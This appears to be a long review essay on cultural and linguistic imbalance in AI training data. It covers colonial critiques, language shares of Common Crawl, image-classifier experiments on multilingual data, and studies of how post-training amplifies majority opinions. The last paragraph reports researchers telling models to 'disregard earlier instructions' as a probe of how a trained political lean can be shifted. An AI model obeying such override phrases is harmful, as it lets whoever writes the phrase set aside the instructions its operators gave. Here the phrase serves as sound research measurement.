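A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve empire, is that companies collect text where people write online, build products for customers who can pay, and send the labelling to places where wages are low. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, attributes the location of data work to scarce jobs, high youth unemployment and weak regulation. If so, data workers in rich countries should also face poor terms, and they do. American data workers describe exploitation in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and Tech Policy Press reports that Google ended its contract with the labelling firm Appen after American workers asked for a rise from $10 to $14 an hour.

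Much of the evidence for the colonial argument also fits an economic explanation. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many labelling workers live in formerly colonised places. But most poor countries are former colonies, so any industry looking for low wages would hire there.

The two accounts also do not entirely compete, because colonial rule may be why wages are low and why people speak English or French. Pidoux and colleagues cite France and Madagascar as a case where outsourcing follows colonial ties as well as labour costs. If a comparison of countries with the same wages and the same number of French speakers found that colonial history made no further difference, this would not refute the colonial argument, because the comparison would have controlled for the main ways that history could have an effect.

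The accounts do part ways in a few places where someone could look:

- If colonial ties matter beyond wages and language, French companies should favour Madagascar over the Democratic Republic of Congo, where many people also speak French but Belgium ruled. Differences in security and internet connections would complicate the comparison.
- As more Nigerians go online, the plainer account predicts that Nigeria's share of training data will grow in step. Coloniality predicts a lag, because developers' filters would rank Nigerian writing lower. One could ask readers to match Nigerian and American pages for quality and then see which ones a filter discards. The filter might still penalise Nigerian pages just for being rare, so the test should include unfamiliar writing from a rich country.
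- The plainer account suggests that hiring raters in Lagos will bring in the tastes of Lagos. Quijano would expect less of a change, because in his theory colonised people learned to treat European culture as the way to get ahead. If Nigerian raters also marked the toast answer as the better one, market size would not explain it.

That last prediction seems to be the most distinctive one, and it is easy to test. The writers above argue mostly from history and individual cases, not from comparisons of this kind. Quijano's theory is also hard to refute. Thailand never came under European rule, so if AI systems handled Thai no better than the languages of former colonies, that would fit the plainer account. But it would not count strongly against Quijano's theory, because he holds that European culture became the norm across Asia through military and technological power as well.

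### Whether "colonial" is the right word

The conquest of the Americas killed about 65 million people in less than 50 years, by Quijano's figures, so calling the collection of browsing histories "colonial" can seem grotesque. Segura and Waisbord, whom Couldry and Mejias answer, argue that the methods of data collection are not colonial because they lack brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" is the correct term. The sociologist Antonio Casilli warns against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial, because doing so reduces people in former colonies to victims without agency.

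Couldry and Mejias concede the difference in violence, but reply that colonial methods always varied and that colonisers themselves came to rely on law and supposedly scientific data collection. They argue that colonialism consistently involved a few people claiming the world's resources and justifying the claim as universal reason. This answers the point about violence, but broadening the definition makes colonialism harder to distinguish from any large and self-righteous business. Orit Halpern accepts that colonial history shapes data systems but warns against "historical flattening". She asks researchers to trace particular colonial arrangements into the present instead of drawing broad analogies.

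The objection does much less damage to Quijano. He claims that colonial rankings survived, which does not require anyone today to repeat the conquest.

### China, and developers in the region

Chinese technology companies are hard to explain if coloniality is European. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* uses China to argue that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a fixed essence and neglect its material history. Couldry and Mejias answer that data colonialism has two poles, China and the West. That may preserve the claim about who takes the data, but it weakens the claim about whose standard prevails, because a theory of European cultural dominance does not obviously explain why a Chinese company would spread European norms.

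Birhane's examples are more complicated than her thesis about the West. She mentions facial recognition in Harare, which had a Chinese supplier, according to the article she cites. The technology start-ups she criticises in Addis Ababa, Lagos and Nairobi have leaders from inside and outside Africa. Governments also make choices. Kenya's president has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, and according to Fairwork its parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour violations. Local elites can fit into Quijano's theory, which says that colonisers drew some of the colonised into their institutions, but then responsibility does not lie with the West alone.

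### Cultures as fixed units

Critics who object to "Western values" being imposed on "African problems" seem to assume that there is one set of each. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, makes a related objection to how researchers test AI systems. Softmax is the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, favouring the highest, and Mwesigwa uses it as a metaphor for models that flatten culture into its most frequent expressions. He argues that the tests flatten culture too. Many rely on the work of Geert Hofstede, who defined culture as "collective programming of the mind" and scored countries on six scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. Such tests treat a culture as a stable property of a group, and so risk stereotyping the people they were meant to include.

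Mwesigwa would replace the opening question "what is culture?" with "when is culture?", meaning when and in what relations a cultural difference becomes valid. An assistant that recommends akara to every user in Lagos has learned a fact about Nigeria but still doesn't help someone there who wants cereal. He also draws on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that people could not communicate across cultures if they had nothing in common. On this view, tests should examine how shared capacities relate to particular customs, instead of just listing differences.

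He is writing about evaluation, but his objection also applies to careless versions of the colonial argument. The better versions can be defended. Mohamed and colleagues warn against binaries such as "West and the rest". Quijano held that colonial power had produced the racial categories, so he could hardly have thought them natural. Birhane's case against mammograms rests on patients' ages, the stage of their disease and the treatments available, and doesn't assume an African essence.

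Mwesigwa's proposal is still mostly conceptual. Measuring a performance gap requires sorting people into groups, however crudely, and developers cannot yet use the question "when is culture?" to decide which groups to use. The most practical lesson is probably to choose groups for each task and expect them to be wrong for the next one.

### Responsibility without a number

The historical argument matters most in deciding who should act. If Yoruba text is scarce only because few Yoruba speakers have paid for software, a company might reasonably wait for the market to grow. But the case that the company should help pay for a remedy is stronger if the text is scarce partly because colonial schools and offices demanded English, and the company profits from the result. The case for improving labelling conditions depends less on history, because clients who can choose among many suppliers can demand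 better terms. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve when clients insist.

Colonial history may explain why a language has little text, but not whether doubling the text would cut errors by half or by a twentieth. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the reduction depends on constants that researchers have to estimate by training models. A worse history also doesn't imply a larger gain from more data. For example, changing the racial balance of the chest X-rays made no measurable difference to accuracy.

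By this argument, collecting more representative data can itself continue colonial relations. If a foreign company recorded thousands of hours of Yoruba speech, paid little for it and kept the recordings, its dataset would be more representative, but the project would be another example of what Couldry and Mejias call data colonialism. This is one reason some projects leave ownership of the data with the community that speaks the language.

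## What counts of training data show

Researchers have counted photographs, web pages and labels to see whether a few countries and languages dominate training data. Most of the imbalances they found are very large. It is less clear how much researchers can learn about a model's behaviour from these counts.

### Bridegrooms labelled as chain mail

In the 2010s, developers who needed photographs to train an image classifier often used ImageNet or Open Images, two large free collections. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to identify the countries the photographs came from. About 45 per cent of the photographs they could locate in ImageNet, and more than 32 per cent of those in Open Images, came from the United States. China supplied 1 per cent of each collection and India about 2 per cent, although each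 country had more than a sixth of the world's population. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images, and a smaller proportion of those in ImageNet.

They then tested a classifier trained on each collection. Workers in Hyderabad searched the web for pictures of bridegrooms from communities they identified with. The ImageNet classifier tended to label these men "chain mail", a kind of armour, and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment". In every picture the researchers examined, the man's face influenced the label more than his clothes did. When the researchers compared photographs by country, the Open Images classifier gave consistently high scores to bridegrooms from the United States and Australia, but its scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied much more. Some other categories showed little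 difference between countries.

One would expect this result from the counts, but it doesn't show that the missing photographs caused it, since Shankar and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers with more Indian pictures. The real gap may also have been larger than the measured one. The workers found their pictures with web search, and another classifier helped select the photographs for the comparison by country, so pictures of weddings that such software fails to recognise were unlikely to enter the test.

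Public datasets of text, speech and video cover more languages and places than they did in 2013, but the balance among those languages and places has not improved significantly.

### Pages per speaker

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. About once a month it publishes a new crawl, usually of more than two billion pages. According to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites, at least 64 per cent of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Common Crawl's crawler favours pages near the centre of the web's network of links, so a little-known blog about akara gets low priority.

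*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages in a crawl from early 2026 beside their numbers of speakers. The last column of the table below gives the ratio of the two, scaled so that English equals 1.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 1.9 |
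| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | 1 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.2 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.17 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Icelandic has nearly four times as many pages as Tagalog, which has about 200 times as many speakers. The number of pages in a language tracks its speakers' wealth much more closely than the size of their population. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) compares speakers with web addresses and finds that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are under-represented, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Tagalog is a slightly misleading case because, as Burkert and colleagues point out, most of the Philippine web is in English, so Filipinos may be better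 represented than their language.

Counts of web pages by country suggest that English training data underrepresents many English speakers outside the United States. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a dataset of English text that Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. In their sample, 51.3 per cent of pages were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

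A server's location is a poor guide to where a writer is, since many websites rent space in foreign data centres. Web addresses offer another rough measure. According to Common Crawl, 29.7 per cent of pages in 2026 had addresses with a European ending, such as .de, and 0.6 per cent had an African one, but 45 per cent ended in .com or .net, which are used worldwide. If a blogger in Lagos has a .com address and rents space in Virginia, the blog counts as American by server location and cannot be placed by its address.

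The share of English on the web depends on whether one counts pages, websites or language versions of websites. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English made up 40.6 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl. Among websites, its share was 49.5 per cent in August, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, a group that studies linguistic diversity online, estimates that 15 per cent of sites exist in several languages, with an average of five each. That makes 160 language versions for every 100 sites. If half of all sites have an English version, English accounts for 50 of those 160 versions, or about 31 per cent.

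The software that identifies languages adds its own errors. It recognises 160 languages, and Common Crawl bases its published shares on only the first language the software lists for each page. Burkert and colleagues warn that the software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. These errors are far too small to explain the roughly 800-fold difference in pages per speaker between Icelandic and Tagalog, which both use the Latin alphabet.

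### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on raw web pages. The makers of C4 started with 1.4 trillion tokens of English (here, words and punctuation marks) and kept 156 billion, or 11 per cent. They dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and every page with fewer than five sentences. These rules could easily remove the list of ingredients from a recipe, whether for akara or pancakes. They also dropped any page that software rated less than 99 per cent likely to be in English, which might exclude a page whose writer often switched into Yoruba.

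Another rule removed any page that contained a single word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Judging by the sizes that Dodge and colleagues give for C4 with and without this rule, it removed about 8 per cent of the remaining pages but 21 per cent of the remaining text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word.

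Dodge and colleagues found that the word-list rule disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. Because the rule matches words regardless of context, it can remove sexual-health advice as well as pornography.

Other filters are meant to select good text instead of removing bad text, so someone has to decide what counts as good. One well-known method keeps pages that users of the discussion site Reddit have linked to. *BLOOM* (2022), which introduces a multilingual language model, cites research showing that models trained on data chosen this way favour views centred on the United States.

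Developers also often filter collections of captioned images with a model that scores how well each picture matches its caption. *BLOOM* mentions one project in which such a filter made the dataset more biased because the scoring model was itself biased. This could happen if a scoring model mistook an Indian bridegroom's wedding clothes for chain mail and gave an accurately captioned photograph a low score. The filter would then remove the photograph, leaving the next model even fewer Indian weddings to learn from.

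### Who labels the data

Pretraining can use unlabelled pages, but post-training and testing depend on people's judgements. A language can have plenty of unlabelled text but few such judgements, as Persian does. Mortazavi and colleagues reviewed 34 collections of Persian text, one with 72.9 billion tokens, and concluded that the language does not lack raw text. They then compared the amounts of labelled Persian and English for each task.

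Common Crawl has about 58 English pages for every Persian one. If labelled data followed the same ratio, there would be one Persian label for every 58 English labels. Persian had at least that proportion of labels for sentence structure and for marking names in news articles, but a smaller proportion for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison is rough because it depends on which English dataset is used to represent each task.

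Mortazavi and colleagues also found little data on which answers people prefer, and little labelled text in varieties of Persian other than standard Iranian Persian. A developer could therefore pretrain a model on billions of words by Iranians and still have to rely mostly on the preferences of non-Iranians in post-training.

A count of labels does not show who made them. Some papers describe their annotators, and the groups can be very small. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) hired two undergraduates who spoke Arabic as their first language to sort names, dishes, drinks and clothes into Arab and Western for *Having Beer after Prayer?*. The two agreed almost all the time, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but a cook in Sudan or a tailor in Morocco might classify the same items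 differently.

The number of people a labelling firm employs in Kenya does not show what share of the ratings used to train a particular commercial assistant came from them.

### Where counts and behaviour agree

Across languages, counts of training data predict at least one ability, translation, well. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three other models compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl pages. This means that each tenfold increase in share goes with roughly the same gain in quality, whether the increase is from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent or from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

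However, the correlation does not isolate the effect of a language's share of pages, because every leading developer also gives most of the languages with the largest shares special attention in post-training and testing. The disadvantage of languages with few pages has shrunk with successive models, while the share of websites in English hardly changed in the year to August 2026. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how developers use the text rather than from a more balanced web.

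Models that translated well also did not always have a good grasp of grammar. Burkert and colleagues showed the models sentences and asked whether each contained a mistake. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and some models that translated competently did little better than chance. Low scores were expected, because linguists had written the sentences to fool language models, and each sentence had to fool at least two of five test models.

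Researchers can also count how often a dataset uses positive or negative words near mentions of a group. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, on 294,000 questions that compared pairs of ethnic groups, such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. C4, a dataset of the kind used to train the model, had a similar slant. Of the words expressing approval or disapproval in the same paragraph as "Jewish", 73.2 per cent were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap disappeared in C4's articles from Al Jazeera. These results suggest that such counts may predict a model's behaviour, but two groups are too few to show that they do so in general.

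### Arabic text about Western life

Text in Arabic can be about Western subjects. Naous and colleagues tested whether language models favour Western items in Arabic text, using 250 sentences adapted from posts on X (formerly Twitter), each with a gap that only an Arab item would suit. In one example, the writer boasts of Arab cooking skills and then says, "today I made ...". The researchers paired Arab dishes with Western ones and recorded how often a model assigned a higher probability to the Western dish. They did the same for names, drinks and other items. An ideal model would score close to 0 per cent. The 16 models mostly scored between 40 and 60 per cent, and even those trained only on Arabic did badly.

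To test whether the training text caused the bias, Naous and colleagues trained a simple model on each of six Arabic text collections. The model predicts each word from the previous three, using only counts of how often words occur together, so its preferences directly reflect the collection. Wikipedia produced the most Western preferences, followed by international news and general web pages. Local news and posts from X produced the least Western preferences. The test sentences also came from X, which may have favoured that collection but doesn't explain the result for local news.

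The researchers attribute Arabic Wikipedia's Western slant to its many articles on Western subjects. They suspect that the slant in Arabic web pages is due to text machine-translated from languages such as English. This is a problem for developers who treat Wikipedia as a model of good writing, because a quality filter that keeps pages resembling an encyclopedia could make an Arabic dataset more Western as well as cleaner.

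Databases can also be lopsided. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) reports that an earlier study found Arabic names for 11,436 Western places but only 1,061 Arab ones in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Using OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, raised the Arab total to 23,765, so many names missing from the first source were already available in digital form.

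### When a common word is a bad sign

Naous and Xu then tested whether models handle an item better if it appears more often in the data. They gave models short passages and asked them to pick out the dish, person or place. Accuracy was generally highest for items that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. It was often poor for items that occurred fewer than ten times, as the theory of small samples predicts, but it also fell for items that occurred more than a million times, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

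One proposed explanation for models' errors with Arabic names is that many of the most frequent names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". A model failed to identify it as a dish in an Arabic passage but succeeded with the same passage in English, where "makloube" can only be the food. The model also recognized lasagna in Arabic, because imported names rarely have a second meaning. Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the confusion. For instance, the Moroccan town of Ouezzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

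Tokenization, the splitting of text into units called tokens before the model processes it, can make this worse. A very common word usually gets its own token. The model then receives the same token for the dish and the adjective, and can tell them apart only by the surrounding words. Accuracy was lowest for single-token names, and it was lower in models with very large Arabic vocabularies, where more words have their own token.

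The effect is clearest for places. In Arabic passages, Meta's Llama 3.3 found 95.6 per cent of Western places but only 80.7 per cent of Arab ones. In English, the figures were 99.9 and 98.6 per cent. Among frequent Arab place names, Naous and Xu found that the largest models barely reached 70 per cent on those with several meanings, while most models reached nearly 90 per cent on the rest. Llama found about 90 per cent of the frequent Western places in Arabic text, whatever country they were in, and models' better general performance in English would not explain that.

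This is consistent with the rule that a model makes fewer errors on a group as it trains on more examples of that group. Searching a dataset for a word is a poor way to count examples of the thing it names, since a million occurrences of the word for makloube may include relatively few about food.

Double meanings do not explain every preference for Western items. When Naous and Xu repeated the gap-filling test in English, the models chose Arab names and places more readily than they had in Arabic, but they had difficulty with food and drink in both languages. Yet Llama picked out Arab and Western dishes about equally well in Arabic passages, at 84.1 and 84.7 per cent, so a model can evidently recognise a dish and still not suggest it.

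### From a share to an effect

Naous and Xu counted names in mC4, a public collection made from Common Crawl, because the developers of leading multilingual models do not disclose their training data. The language shares in the table above have the same limitation, because they describe raw text that developers can filter, repeat in part and combine with other text before training.

Even if the exact proportions were known, a small share of the training data can still be a large amount of text. In a crawl of two billion pages, Arabic's 0.65 per cent is 13 million pages, while Fijian's 0.0001 per cent is 2,000. A shortage of text could plausibly explain why a model writes poor Fijian, but it is a much weaker explanation for why a model that writes fluent Arabic suggests an alcoholic drink to someone who has just been to prayers.

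## Experiments that change the data and retrain the model

Retraining a model on different data can show how it would have behaved with more Arabic pages or pictures of Indian weddings, which counting them in the existing data cannot. Retraining is expensive, so the large experiments come mainly from Google and Meta, and they use models that match pictures with captions. Experiments on language models usually change only the training that comes after pretraining.

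### English captions only, or the whole web

Developers who collect captioned pictures from the web often keep only those with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested how this filtering harms models. They trained a model called SigLIP on three versions of one large collection: pictures with English captions only, pictures with captions in any language, and that second set with every caption machine-translated into English.

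SigLIP has two parts, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training moves the two lists closer together when the picture and text match, and further apart when they don't. To classify a photograph, the trained model compares the photograph's list with the lists for a set of names, such as "CN Tower", and picks the name whose list is closest.

Every model processed 10 billion pairs with the same settings and computing power. The researchers trained three copies on each version of the data, from different random starting points, to see how much the scores varied by chance. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

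| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English-only model tended to mislabel foreign landmarks as similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, it labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. Training on translated global data raised accuracy on landmarks by 5.6 points but lowered it by 2.1 points on ImageNet, whose test pictures are mostly Western, and by about 5 points on a test of matching everyday scenes to captions.

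Recognition improved much more for landmarks than for objects. A likely reason is that a model needs training images of the Milad Tower paired with its name to recognise it, whereas much of what it learns from chairs in Ohio also applies to chairs in Lagos.

Without translation, the gains on the two object tests were too small to distinguish from chance. The answer options in these tests are in English, so a model that has learned an object's name only in Turkish may be unable to use that knowledge. To take language out of the comparison, Pouget and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image half to guess which country a GeoDE photograph came from, using 25 examples per country. The classifier was correct 23.2 per cent of the time with the English-only model, 37.1 per cent with the global model and 36.5 per cent with the translated one. The global and translated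 models had evidently both learned something from the foreign pictures, whatever language the captions were in.

Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, records each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9 per cent of objects in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4 per cent in the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points. Some of that reduction probably came from lower accuracy in the richest homes, because accuracy fell on photographs from North America and Europe. About five sixths of the gap remained, so the English filter cannot be its main cause.

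A weakness of the design is that it changes the variety of the data as well as its origin. The English pairs are a subset of the global ones, and every model processed the same number of pairs, so the English-only model was probably trained on fewer distinct pictures, with each repeated more often.

### Finishing in English

To remedy the drop in performance on Western tests, Pouget and colleagues propose pretraining on the translated global data and then fine-tuning briefly on English captions alone. They tried several training schedules of the same total length.

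| Training schedule | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated global only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English, then global for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Both mixed throughout, equal parts | 48.3 | 69.7 |
| Both mixed throughout, five parts English to one global | 46.4 | 70.3 |

Finishing the training in English restored the ImageNet score almost completely, but kept only about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. A developer who reports ImageNet scores can therefore keep those 2 points with almost no loss on that benchmark, but someone who wants a model that recognises buildings in Iran loses most of the benefit.

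A model trained in the opposite order, first on English data and then on global data, did about as well on landmarks, but its ImageNet score was nearly 2 points lower. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training worked at least as well as fine-tuning, and equal parts gave a reasonable compromise. Fine-tuning is cheaper for a developer who already has a global model, because fine-tuning it on English data often costs less than a twelfth as much as training a new model on a mixture.

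### Does English have to lose?

In a smaller experiment, Western and global scores rose together. For *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) used a filter model to score how well 128 million pictures from the web matched their captions. Only about a third of the captions were in English, but pictures with English captions made up most of the top-scoring fifth. When the researchers translated all the captions into English before scoring, pictures whose captions were originally in other languages made up most of the top fifth.

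They then trained the same model on each selection. Translating the captions first raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.6 to 32.9 per cent, and accuracy in the worst-scoring region of GeoDE from 68.8 to 70.9 per cent. Keeping the best pairs from both rankings raised these figures further, to 33.6 and 72.5 per cent. A selection restricted to English captions reached only 28.3 and 66.6 per cent.

The gain came from the choice of pictures, not from the translated text. When the researchers kept the original selection but translated its captions, ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.4 per cent, probably because machine translation adds mistakes. This is good evidence that the scoring model had discarded useful pictures because of the language of their captions.

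This result may differ from Pouget and colleagues' because the English-only selection here had only 16 million pairs, so adding good foreign pictures helped. In a much larger collection, foreign pictures take up training time that could have gone to more English examples.

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, removed the trade-off by using a larger model and longer training along with the added data. They built a separate list of concepts for each language from Wikipedia and a multilingual dictionary, because the same string of letters can mean different things in different languages ("mit", for example, means "with" in German). They then limited how often common concepts appeared, using a different limit for each language, so that rare concepts made up the same share of matches in every language. They also lengthened the training in proportion to the added data, so that non-English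 examples did not displace English ones.

Adding data from the rest of the world made even a model of the largest size in OpenAI's original series worse at English tasks. Making the same change to a bigger model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 80.5 to 81.3 per cent. This fits the theory that a model with limited capacity learns least about whatever lowers its average loss least. But the worldwide model also had more training in total than the English one, so the result doesn't show that foreign data would help if both had the same amount of training.

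### From one billion pictures to a hundred billion

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, varied the number of distinct pictures and kept their origin the same. They collected 100 billion captioned pictures without a language filter and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model processed 100 billion captioned pictures in total, counting repeats, so training went through the smallest sample 100 times and the full collection once. These are the percentages correct for their largest model.

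| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the country (Dollar Street) | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Guess the country (GeoDE) | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Recognise landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Recognise household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Recognise everyday objects (GeoDE) | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on 100 billion pictures is vital for "truly inclusive" systems. Their argument relies heavily on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pictures, accuracy on that test rose by 5.4 points for photographs from Dollar Street, while accuracy at recognizing the objects in the same collection rose by 1.2. A model might get better at identifying a country from its plants or electrical sockets without becoming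 more useful to the people who live there.

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pictures also had little effect on the income gap. It narrowed from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the smallest of the three models, but widened from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle one. In the largest, it fell from 33.0 to 32.1, almost exactly where it had been with 1 billion pictures. Differences between GeoDE's regions shrank in all three models, though they were only a few points to begin with.

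More data did not reduce gender stereotypes. When matching random ImageNet pictures to either "Male" or "Female", the models chose "Male" about 85 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the training dataset. They also associated men's and women's faces with different occupations, such as "secretary" or "manager", as strongly after training on 100 billion pictures as on 10 billion. Suresh and Guttag's account of historical bias predicts this, because a larger sample of the same web contains the same associations.

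It is also unclear how much of the improvement carries over to systems that generate text. Wang and colleagues built their image models into PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, and found no consistent gain from the larger datasets, but most of the tasks they used were not about culture.

### Removing a filter and raising rare languages

Wang and colleagues also tested two choices that developers can make easily. One is the quality filter. They used a well-known image-text model to select 5 billion English pairs whose text matched the image well, and a filter they trained on unfiltered web data to select another 5 billion. They compared both sets with a random English sample of the same size. The well-known filter gave the best results on Western tests, but both filters did worse than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity. Training a filter on multilingual data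 did not solve the problem.

Pouget and colleagues applied a filter to both the English and the global data, compared what was left, and found that the global data kept its advantage. This is compatible with filtering being harmful, because a filter can harm both datasets and still leave the global one ahead.

The other choice is how often a model sees rare languages. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8 per cent of the collection. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1 per cent and filled the remaining 93 per cent with the original data. Hindi's share rose less than fourfold, while Maori's rose a thousandfold from 0.001 per cent. The model became considerably better at matching pictures with captions in the seven languages and slightly worse in the others, and its average over all languages rose.

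This is encouraging because the method requires no new data, but the test measures language better than culture. It contains 3,600 pictures with captions in 36 languages. Pouget and colleagues inspected it and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars. A model could improve a great deal on these captions by learning words for common objects, such as the Telugu word for "car", without learning more about the cultures pictured.

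### Eleven mixtures of American opinion

Questions about values, unlike recognising a tower, usually have no right answer, and the concern is whether a model exaggerates the majority view in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They selected multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which the majority answers of two groups differed. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for two levels of education and 104 for two religious groups. These groups are all within one country, so the results are about how training treats majorities in general, not about national cultures.

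For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven training sets. The first contained only one group's answers, the last contained only the other's, and the rest went up in steps of 10 per cent. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets, using combinations of three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to give a chosen answer a higher probability than a rejected one.
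- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

Every model began with SFT. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, making five training paths.

Liu and colleagues measure the outcome by counting the questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. The agreement score is the first group's share of the two counts combined. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from one half than the first group's share of the training examples, in the same direction. Suppose 70 per cent of the examples give Democratic answers, and the finished model gives the Democratic majority answer on 90 questions and the Republican one on 10. Agreement is 0.9 and amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The highest possible amplification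 score for that mixture is 0.3, when the model always gives the Democratic answer.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on reworded questions from the training set. Amplification was strongest after SFT alone and after the two paths that ended in DPO. It was weaker when GRPO came last, and weakest when the order was SFT, DPO, GRPO. The path made more difference than the model or the pair of groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO stops changing a model once most of its answers agree, because GRPO learns from differences in reward and few of those differences remain.

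The models also moved towards the majority on questions that the training had not covered, but less strongly, and this shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the examples.

Always picking the most likely answer would be enough to cause amplification, since a model would then recommend the breakfast found in 70 per cent of texts every time. But the researchers still found amplification when they used the models' full probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that training on examples moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, unless these models stopped training well before their probabilities matched those frequencies.

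When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers roughly matched the mixture of examples, so that 70 per cent Democratic examples led to about 70 per cent Democratic answers. The models still picked up the imbalance, but they no longer exaggerated it much.

The score treats each group as if it had one opinion. If 55 per cent of Democrats choose an answer, every "Democratic" example gives that answer, and the training data omits the views of the other 45 per cent. A model that shows no amplification on this measure could therefore still misrepresent both parties.

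### Correcting a lean, and passing it on

Liu and colleagues next tried to reverse the partisan lean they had trained into the models. They took eleven versions of Meta's Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version's agreement close to one half. DPO on balanced data left agreement near its starting level, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. On some training paths that included GRPO, no mixture made the model neutral.

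Developers therefore face a tradeoff. SFT amplifies an imbalance in the data more than GRPO does, but the resulting bias is easy to correct, whereas GRPO can make an existing bias very hard to remove. Training on balanced data may not balance a model that earlier training has already biased.

The agreement score can also hide that history. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the opposing party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage changed their answers on 39 per cent of the relevant questions, compared with 14 per cent for those that had leaned Democratic from the start.

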